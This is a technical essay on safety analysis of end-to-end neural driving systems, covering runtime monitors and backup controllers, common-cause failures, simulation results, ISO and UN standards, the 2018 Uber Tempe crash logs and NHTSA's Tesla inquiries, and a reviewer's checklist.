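Intervening at 40 m is still too late to prevent the collision, although it lowers the impact speed from about 13 m/s to 6.3 m/s. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, recommends that monitors intervene before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. The 43.3 m limit already includes the actuation delay, but waiting for three matching radar readings at 20 readings a second can add another 0.15 s, or 3 m. Allowing 1 m for measurement error raises the threshold to 47.3 m.

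The boundary therefore has to separate states from which the car can still stop from states in which it can't, even if it has not yet touched anything. For a stationary obstacle, an engineer can write this as

$$h = g - 10 - \frac{v^2}{12},$$

where *g* is the gap in metres, *v* is the speed, and 10 m is a fixed allowance for the delay at 20 m/s. The car can stop in time as long as *h* is not negative. At 20 m/s and 40 m, *h* is −3.3 m.

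A monitor can use this boundary in different ways. A switching monitor waits until *h* is close to zero, then replaces the network's command with a prepared manoeuvre. A filtering monitor changes the command as little as it can while limiting how fast *h* falls. If it requires *h* to fall no faster than *k* times its current value, the car must brake at

$$b \ge 6\left(1 - \frac{k\,h}{v}\right).$$

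With *k* = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at a gap of 83.3 m, 3 m/s² at 63.3 m and the full 6 m/s² at 43.3 m. If the network brakes harder than the filter requires, its command passes through unchanged. The filter acts earlier and more gently than a switch, which gives the car behind more time to react, but it also intervenes in more approaches that the network would have handled safely.

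### Checking the planned path

If the network outputs a path, the monitor can check it before the car follows it. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step monitor of this kind, built around the driving networks UniAD, VAD and TCP.

1. A separate network builds an overhead map of the surroundings from the camera images.
2. A simple model of vehicle motion predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds if it follows the path, and where other road users will be if they continue as they are.
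3. The monitor enlarges the predicted outlines, by up to 30% for the car and 100% for other vehicles, to allow for errors.
4. It records a hazard if the outlines overlap and the predicted collision has not moved further into the future since the previous check.
5. When four of the last five checks record a hazard, a backup controller takes over. The network regains control after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

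The backup controller plans a way around stationary obstacles and sets the speed with a standard car-following formula. Wang and colleagues set the formula's constants for comfortable braking and maximum acceleration to 20 m/s² and 11 m/s², though no ordinary car can brake at 20 m/s². With these settings and a target speed of 20 m/s, the formula commands only 3 m/s² of braking at a gap of 43.3 m, half of what the car in the example needs. It does not command 6 m/s² until the gap is about 30 m, so the car would hit the lorry.

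The argument that the backup controller prevents such collisions assumes accurate perception and an accurate car model, so it would not apply here. An analyst can find this flaw by reading two constants and doing the arithmetic, but cannot check the network's braking rule this way.

The monitor takes about 365 ms per frame, almost all of it to build the map. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because UniAD takes 535 ms. But if a real car ran the checks one after another at that speed, four checks would take almost 1.5 s. The lorry enters the three-second forecast at a gap of 60 m, so the takeover would come at a gap of about 31 m, or somewhat earlier because of the enlarged outlines.

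*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar design that also rejects a command if it would leave the car unable to finish its journey. Its backup controller follows the lane cautiously and slows down. It would have to stop for a standing lorry, so an analyst would need to check whether it slows to a halt.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice between plans

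Pitale and colleagues add three components to their reference design in response to the failures they found. One of them, the Safety Evaluator, applies rules and vehicle dynamics to reject unsafe paths. A dynamics check alone would accept a path that continues at a steady 20 m/s into the lorry, because that motion is physically possible. The evaluator also needs the lorry's position, so the analyst has to find out where that information comes from.

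Their Policy Monitor estimates how much to trust the planner by checking for inputs unlike the training data, uncertain predictions, and predictions that are inconsistent from one moment to the next. One common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to record typical activations on the training data and raise a warning when a new input's activations are more than a set distance from them. This could catch an image washed out by low sun. It probably would not raise a warning for a lorry on a clear day, even if the network had learned to brake late for lorries, because the scene is familiar.

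*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested several monitors in simulation and shows one way such a warning can fail. Its uncertainty monitor requested braking when the planner's scores for its candidate paths were nearly tied in three consecutive updates. In one run the warning did not last for three updates, and the car hit a pedestrian.

The Plan Arbitration component then selects the most confident path that passes both checks. Another run in *AutoAgent0* shows why an analyst should list this component as a controller. Animals were crossing the road, and a safe-distance rule requested braking. But the component replaced the network's path only if the alternative scored higher, and the score also rewarded progress. It kept the network's path, and the car hit the animals. In STPA terms, the component did not provide braking when an obstacle was too close. One remedy is to let a safety check veto a path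 regardless of its score.

HySAFE-AI's lower risk numbers are weak evidence that these additions work, because they are calculated from an assumed detection score of 1, the best possible. With that score, uncertainty estimates reduce the number for phantom objects in unfamiliar scenes from 162 to 54, and a check against the navigation command reduces the number for misread instructions from 100 to 50. If uncertainty estimates improved the score for phantom objects only from 3 to 2, the number would be 108. Wang and colleagues measured their own monitor's performance, and it missed about one in 17 necessary takeovers.

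### What STPA found in a guarded flight controller

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a 2022 study led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A run-time assurance layer would monitor the network's commands and adjust any that risked a collision or would take the aircraft outside its permitted airspace.

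The adjusted command would go to a control selector, which would pass either that command or the safety pilot's to the aircraft. Another monitor would switch the selector to the pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, or if the pilot asked for control.

The analysis covers the network's output with five requirements. Its explanation for an unsafe command is that training may not have taken the safety constraints into account. For the assurance layer's output there are 16 requirements, and the causes are much more specific:

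- The layer could calculate from a wrong position report, or from a separation distance that somebody had entered wrongly.
- It could send a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots.
- The calculation could take longer than its time slot.
- No safe command might exist, for example because the crew had switched the layer off and then on again when the aircraft was already too close.
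- The layer contains no information about the lead aircraft's jet wash, so it could steer the wingman into it.

An engineer can act on each of these entries, although a longer list does not prove that the analysis was better. The second entry, for example, leads to a requirement that the layer and selector use the same units. The analysis also showed that the two monitors could interfere with each other. If the assurance layer commanded a turn beyond the other monitor's limits, the selector would switch to the pilot, possibly in the middle of avoiding a collision. The layer must therefore stay within those limits.

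The study left acceptable rates for missed hazards and false alarms to the design stage. It describes its requirements as early work, and the flight test was hypothetical, so the analysis could not show whether the requirements were sufficient.

### Failures that affect the network and the monitor together

In the flight study's control structure, the same position report goes to the network, the assurance layer, the envelope monitor and the pilot's instruments. The assurance layer therefore shares an input with the primary controller, although the study calls it completely independent of that controller. An error in the report could make the network steer too close to the lead aircraft and also keep the assurance layer from intervening. The study's safeguard against this is the safety pilot, who can compare the instruments with the view out of the window.

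The monitors that Kou and colleagues propose for their highway function have a similar weakness. The EgoMotion Monitor checks the car's movement, the Perception Monitor checks perception quality, and the Trajectory Monitor checks whether the planned path is reasonable. They exchange data with the system's own data-processing, perception and planning modules but have no separate sensors. If perception places the lorry at 60 m when it is at 40 m, a Trajectory Monitor that uses this figure will approve the late stop. The monitors are more useful for giving developers feedback, for example by passing perception faults to the team that trains the network.

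Argus uses a separate network to build its map, but that network and the driving network both depend on cameras. The separate network protects against a mistake that only one of them makes, such as misjudging a narrow trailer, but low sun can blind the cameras and affect both.

The analyst needs to know how often the monitor works in the situations where the network fails, and the monitor's overall success rate does not show this. Suppose the driving network misses one stationary lorry in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both miss about one lorry in 100,000. But if a tenth of the network's misses happen in low sun that also blinds the monitor, both miss about one in 9,200, or 11 times as many.

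Even a radar monitor can share a cause of failure with the network. If it takes the car's speed from the same wheel sensors, and they read 15 m/s when the car is doing 20 m/s, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 26.3 m and does not intervene at 40 m, although its radar reading is correct. It can avoid this by using the closing speed, which radar measures directly. Errors in the assumed grip are harder to avoid. On a wet road the car needs 60 m to stop, and a monitor set for a deceleration of 6 m/s² will act too late even with perfect measurements. The designer could set the threshold at 60 m in all weather, but the monitor would then intervene more often on dry roads.

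### Results in simulation

*AutoAgent0* added its layers one at a time to a camera-only driving network without retraining it. The separate detection component also uses lidar. The tests used a simulated benchmark of unusual situations.

| Set-up | Collisions per route | Successful routes | Interventions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | None |
| With a rule-based check of each path | 0.095 | 60.0% | Not available |
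| With better detection of the surroundings as well | 0.050 | 74.0% | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% | 20.3 |
| The same, with perfect information about the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% | 26.2 |

The check removed almost four-fifths of the collisions, but fewer routes succeeded because the car could often only brake after a rejection. Better detection improved both figures. In the recovery stage, an AI model that interprets images chooses manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and the check has to approve each one. With this stage, the car got past more blockages but collided almost three times as often as with braking alone. Which version is safer depends on which hazards the analysis includes, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

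The same study tested six other monitor set-ups, and all of them lowered the success rate below the 63.8% that the network achieved alone on those routes. The uncertainty monitor had the lowest rate, at 46.3%. The comparison probably favours the new system, because its developers adapted the other set-ups themselves and ran each route only once. The study also reports no collision rates for the other set-ups, so their low success rates may partly reflect cars that stopped safely and ran out of time.

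Argus improved UniAD's success rate on 220 simulated routes from 14% to 40%, and to 52% when the simulator gave it perfect information about its surroundings. Collisions per kilometre fell from 10.7 to 4.9, and to 3.9 with perfect information. Better perception would therefore remove only about a fifth of the remaining collisions. The rest must come from the monitor's rules, the backup controller, or situations with no safe manoeuvre left. On a second set of 20 longer routes, no version completed any route without a violation.

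These are large improvements to weak drivers in simulation, so they do not show how much a monitor would add to a commercial system that rarely collides.

### False interventions and conflicting commands

Some interventions create new hazards. Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it happens in the three seconds before a violation. By this measure, 36% of their takeovers were unnecessary, compared with 31% when the system had perfect information. The measure can misclassify successful takeovers, because they prevent the violation that would mark them as necessary, but a high rate of false alarms is still plausible.

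A radar monitor can cause a collision if it mistakes a sign gantry for a lorry and brakes fully. If the driver of a car 10 m behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 6 m/s. Requiring three matching readings before braking filters out random errors but not this one, because the gantry returns the same echo every time.

False interventions can outnumber necessary ones. If the car meets a standing lorry every 10,000 km and the network fails to stop for one in 100, the monitor is needed once in a million kilometres. With one false intervention every 10,000 km, the monitor would brake unnecessarily 100 times for each lorry it stopped for. Braking at 3 m/s² from 76.7 m reduces the harm from false interventions because the driver behind has more time to respond.

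Two controllers can also issue commands that are safe separately but dangerous together. Suppose the network starts to steer around the lorry and the monitor applies full braking. Full braking leaves the tyres very little grip for steering, so the car may neither stop in time nor get around the lorry. The designer can avoid this by making the arbitrator choose one complete plan instead of combining one controller's steering with the other's braking.

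The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it slows the car to 10 m/s and hands back control, a network that still overestimates the gap may accelerate again. The monitor would then have to intervene repeatedly, with a shorter gap each time. A latched monitor keeps control until the car has stopped or the lane is clear. An analyst would find the early release under the fourth type of unsafe control action, which covers braking that stops too soon.

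### Handing control to the driver

Kou and colleagues propose a response system in which a decision module chooses among four levels according to the type and severity of the risk: a request for the driver to take over, performance degradation, functional escalation and system deactivation. They say the takeover request might fail because the monitor responds poorly to sudden changes in conditions, the message takes too long to reach the driver's display, the threshold is wrong, or the prompt is too easy to overlook at high speed. They report no takeover times.

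If a driver who has been looking away needs five seconds to take over, the car travels 100 m in that time, so the request would have to come at least 143 m from the lorry. A request at the radar monitor's threshold of 47.3 m would leave the driver 0.2 s before a collision became unavoidable. The system could make things worse by switching itself off, since if it did so 60 m from the lorry, the driver would have about 0.8 s to notice and brake.

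The flight study found a similar problem with its safety pilot, who may take over too late if distracted or unable to see the lead aircraft. It requires pilots to end the test if they become distracted or lose sight of the lead for too long, which relies on distracted pilots noticing that they are distracted. The study also found that a wrong status display could leave the pilot unaware that the aircraft needed their commands.

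A takeover request is better suited to hazards that develop slowly, such as thickening fog or a stretch of road ahead that the system cannot handle. For the lorry, the monitor has to apply the brakes itself, and the request to the driver can follow once the car is slowing down.

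## Judging the analysis against standards and accidents

A safety manager at the carmaker, an independent assessor or a government approval authority reviews the finished analysis. Reviewers tend to start with the standards, but those written for automated driving do not settle how an analyst should draw a network. Accident investigations are a useful second test because they show what people needed to know after a crash and whether they could find it out.

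### What ISO 26262 assumes about software

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (S), exposure (E, how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (C, how easily people can avoid the harm). Together, these ratings give either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D or QM (quality management), which carries no special safety requirements.

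*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, which can be applied to the lorry. A collision at 20 m/s could reach the top severity, S3, and a lorry standing in the lane might count as low exposure, E2. If nobody is supervising the car, controllability is C3 and the result is level B. Assuming instead an alert driver who can easily brake changes the controllability rating to C1 and the result to QM, so the same late braking needs no special safety work.

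*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning fits Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. Under Part 6, engineers are supposed to build software as a hierarchy of components, specify each one fully, and verify each refinement against its specification. The hierarchy lets human assessors understand a complex system and check it piece by piece.

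Salay and colleagues argue that an end-to-end network, such as NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, has no components in this sense. Even if someone might interpret the trained network as a set of units with distinct functions, they argue, that structure emerges from training and can change arbitrarily if developers retrain on slightly different data. The network's layers do form an architecture, but they regard it as a generic machine for running whatever training produces. They recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end use.

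That recommendation concerned the first edition of the standard, and a second edition followed in 2018. The argument is also stronger for a monolithic network than for UniAD, whose interfaces remain after retraining even if the values passed through them change meaning. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted Part 6 requirement by requirement, but only for components trained by supervised learning, so the objection to replacing the whole architecture remains.

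Salay and colleagues also found that machine learning introduces new kinds of fault, such as a bad training set, but only one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Since most software fails that way, they judged ISO 26262's existing failure analysis adequate. On their reading, an analysis that stops at "the network's output was wrong" could satisfy ISO 26262 while leaving the fourth step of STPA unfinished.

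### What the later standards ask for

Most of the lorry scenarios involve no malfunction and so fall under ISO 21448, which can require further risk assessment even for a hazard rated QM under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show this for a hands-off driving feature. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same event found that severe injury was possible and the situation was only "normally controllable", so the developer had to assess the remaining risk.

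The developer then needs a reason for accepting that risk, such as showing that the system is at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh any new risk. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers break this overall criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario. To show that the system meets such targets, the developer needs failure rates measured separately for dry roads, wet roads and low sun.

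ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies to AI in road vehicles. According to Pitale and colleagues, it requires safety analysis in every phase of development, but its guidance on techniques is informative, not binding. They add that the AI advice in ISO/TS 5083:2025 largely agrees with ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 deal with the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes the ISO document as requiring proof for specific features in specific environments, with checks at several levels and monitoring after release. UL 4600 organises the case as claims that cover infrastructure, engineering processes and safety culture as well as the vehicle.

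| Document | What it asks of the analysis | Division inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Trace malfunctions to harm in software built from components | Assumed |
| ISO 21448 | Find weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them; justify the remaining risk | None reported |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Analyse safety in every development phase | None reported |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Show acceptable safety for each feature and environment | None reported |
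| UL 4600 | Support every claim with argument and evidence | None reported |

"None reported" is based on published commentary, not on a clause-by-clause reading of the standards. The strongest evidence comes from Pitale and colleagues, who argue for analysing a network's internal architecture and so had good reason to cite any standard that required it. Instead they complain that ISO 21448 gives limited guidance on architectural analysis and that none of the standards has specific provisions for large general-purpose models. These documents therefore give a reviewer little basis for accepting or rejecting an analysis according to how many boxes it uses for the learned controller.

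### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two identical sets. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. Neither set covers systems that only assist a driver.

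The rules were not yet in force in October 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible working party as expecting them to take effect in January 2027. That fits the procedure described by the European Commission (2025), under which a new UN regulation enters into force unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months. UN News (2026) gave "roughly one month", which is hard to reconcile with that procedure.

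The proposal requires manufacturers to document a comprehensive safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects the forum's working papers. Manufacturers also need a safety management system, monitoring after sale, and virtual, track and road tests. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a session report on the same site, explains that the rules depend more on these measures than on tests with fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, also notes that it sets no single performance threshold.

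This is fairly convenient for an end-to-end network, because the manufacturer has to argue about the whole driving task, which is what an opaque-controller analysis describes. UCA-1 becomes a claim that the car brakes in time for stationary vehicles, supported by the boundary tests and monitor results. But someone still has to argue that results from tested scenes carry over to untested ones, which is hard without some idea of why the network succeeds or fails.

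Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems on 2 October 2026. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, the paper describes the problems as limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after accidents. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. The topic is on the GlobalAutoRegs agenda for a December 2026 meeting in The Hague.

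Any change is probably years away, since the group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Its terms of reference require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that singled out end-to-end networks. A rule requiring every manufacturer to be able to reproduce and explain a crash would fit those terms and cover the same difficulty.

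The UK has also raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. Its paper lists drawbacks, including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that information might be withheld. In the lorry example, this would mean approving a network before anyone had told the supplier how hard the car can brake.

### What the logs showed in Tempe

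On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, used separate programs for detection, path prediction and motion planning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the logs to reconstruct what the software had computed at each moment, and published its report in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

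| Seconds before impact | Object classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Outside the car's path | None, at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
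| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Steering no longer possible; withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Starts to slow, sounds an alert |
| 0 | | | Impact at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected Herzberg with plenty of time for the car to stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time her classification changed, it dropped the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also predicted each object's path from its type, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

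Under a rule the designers called action suppression, the software held back hard braking for one second when it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually and warned the operator.

Calculations from the logged speeds separate the effects of these faults. At 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m away. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed 28 m to stop, or 38 m with half a second's delay, so a correct prediction at that point would have saved the pedestrian. At 1.2 s it was about 22 m away, and even instant full braking would have left an impact at roughly 8 m/s (28 km/h). The prediction faults therefore prevented the car from stopping in time, and action suppression then prevented it from slowing substantially before impact.

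In STPA's terms, the lost tracking history corrupted the process model, and action suppression was a flaw in the control algorithm. An analyst observing the car from outside would have written one unsafe control action for both, "brakes too late". Uber could fix each one because the logs recorded them separately. Its engineers made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and removed the suppression. They then ran newer software on the recorded sensor data. It detected and correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

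However, the Board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than the software. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator and these company processes also belong in the control structure, outside the driving software.

Understanding the software wasn't the only way to prevent Herzberg's death, because a separate brake that didn't rely on Uber's classifications would probably have saved her. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while it drove the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

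### What US regulators have established about Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In its release notes for version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, Tesla described the city-driving software as a single end-to-end network that had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla has not published the architecture.

An earlier recall shows how much easier the older software was to correct. In February 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a feature let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Engineers had written the feature with explicit conditions for when it applied. Tesla disabled it with an update, and the behaviour, its cause and the repair were all documented.

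The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has since looked at the system several times, and its documents differ a good deal in what they establish.

| NHTSA document | What it contains | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, closing its Autopilot investigation | Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for what Autopilot allowed | Finding |
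| October 2024, opening an inquiry into about 2.4 million cars | Four reported crashes in glare, fog or dust with Full Self-Driving engaged, one of them fatal to a pedestrian | Reported crashes; no finding of a defect |
| October 2025, opening an inquiry into about 2.9 million cars | 58 reports of traffic violations, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries | Mixture of company reports, complaints and press; no finding of a defect |

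NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler assistance system, apparently played a role. An STPA would place this misuse in the loop between the car and its human supervisor, and NHTSA could identify it without explaining how any neural network worked. The same document criticised Tesla's crash data because the company mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

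The 2024 inquiry is weaker evidence about end-to-end driving than the 2025 inquiry, because its fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the wide release of version 12. The 2025 inquiry includes six reports that Tesla had to submit, each describing a car that entered a junction against a red light with the system engaged and collided with another vehicle. There is good evidence that these crashes happened. The 18 complaints from drivers are allegations, and some concern a car that failed to show the correct signal on its screen, though the planner may not use that display.

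NHTSA wanted to know how well the system detects signals, displays them and responds to them. Tesla may be unable to answer these questions separately for a network that merges detection with response, even with access to every weight and recording. Neither opening document attributes a crash to a misread signal or to a bad decision about a signal read correctly.

Architecture doesn't explain the whole difference from Tempe. The NTSB had completed its investigation of a single crash, involving a test car that logged nearly everything and a developer that cooperated. NHTSA's two documents date from the start of inquiries into millions of customers' cars, so anyone citing them should check the agency's files for later steps. An outsider would also find a modular car no easier to understand than an end-to-end one if its maker kept the logs private. Still, Uber's engineers could name two faults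 in one late stop, and there is no public example of anyone doing that for an end-to-end car.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can send the analysis back on any of the following points.

1. **Does every unsafe control action have a cause below "wrong output", or a safeguard outside the network?** A cause counts if an engineer could check it and would change something as a result, such as a filter that discards recordings of slow traffic. A safeguard counts if the analysis gives its threshold and how often it misses. For UCA-1, a radar monitor that brakes at 47.3 m would do, with test results. If UCA-1 has neither, it stays open, and the car should not drive itself where it could meet a standing lorry.

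2. **Could somebody standing at the roadside check each context?** A context such as "when braking is necessary" fails.

3. **Does every box inside the network carry a label for its evidence?** The labels are specified, tested or assumed. The reviewer should pick a "tested" box and ask to see the intervention, then look for any constraint that depends on an "assumed" one.

4. **Do the safeguards still work when the network fails?** The analysis has to name the sensors and estimates that a monitor shares with the network, and say what happens when each is wrong.

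5. **What has the analyst assumed about the driver?** If a rating fell to QM because a driver would easily cope, the reviewer should ask for measured reaction times from drivers who had been relying on the system, not from drivers told to expect an emergency.

6. **Could the developer reconstruct a crash?** The car should store the network's inputs and commands, the monitors' decisions and the exact software version. The reviewer can test this in an afternoon by choosing a recorded drive and asking the developer to replay it. If the replayed commands differ from the recorded ones, investigators will have the same trouble after a collision.

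7. **What happens when the developer retrains the network?** The unsafe control actions can stand if the car itself is unchanged, but the test results, labels and monitors' miss rates all need a fresh check. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a structurally different network even from identical data, so passing the old driving tests does not show that the old internal boxes are still there.

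Whether a retrained model must be assessed again may become a matter of dispute. A paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs validating, verifying and assessing again. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would spare authorities from re-approving each model update. Because the hazard depends on the network in the car, regardless of who approved it, the reviewer can still require the developer to repeat the checks and keep the results under either approach.
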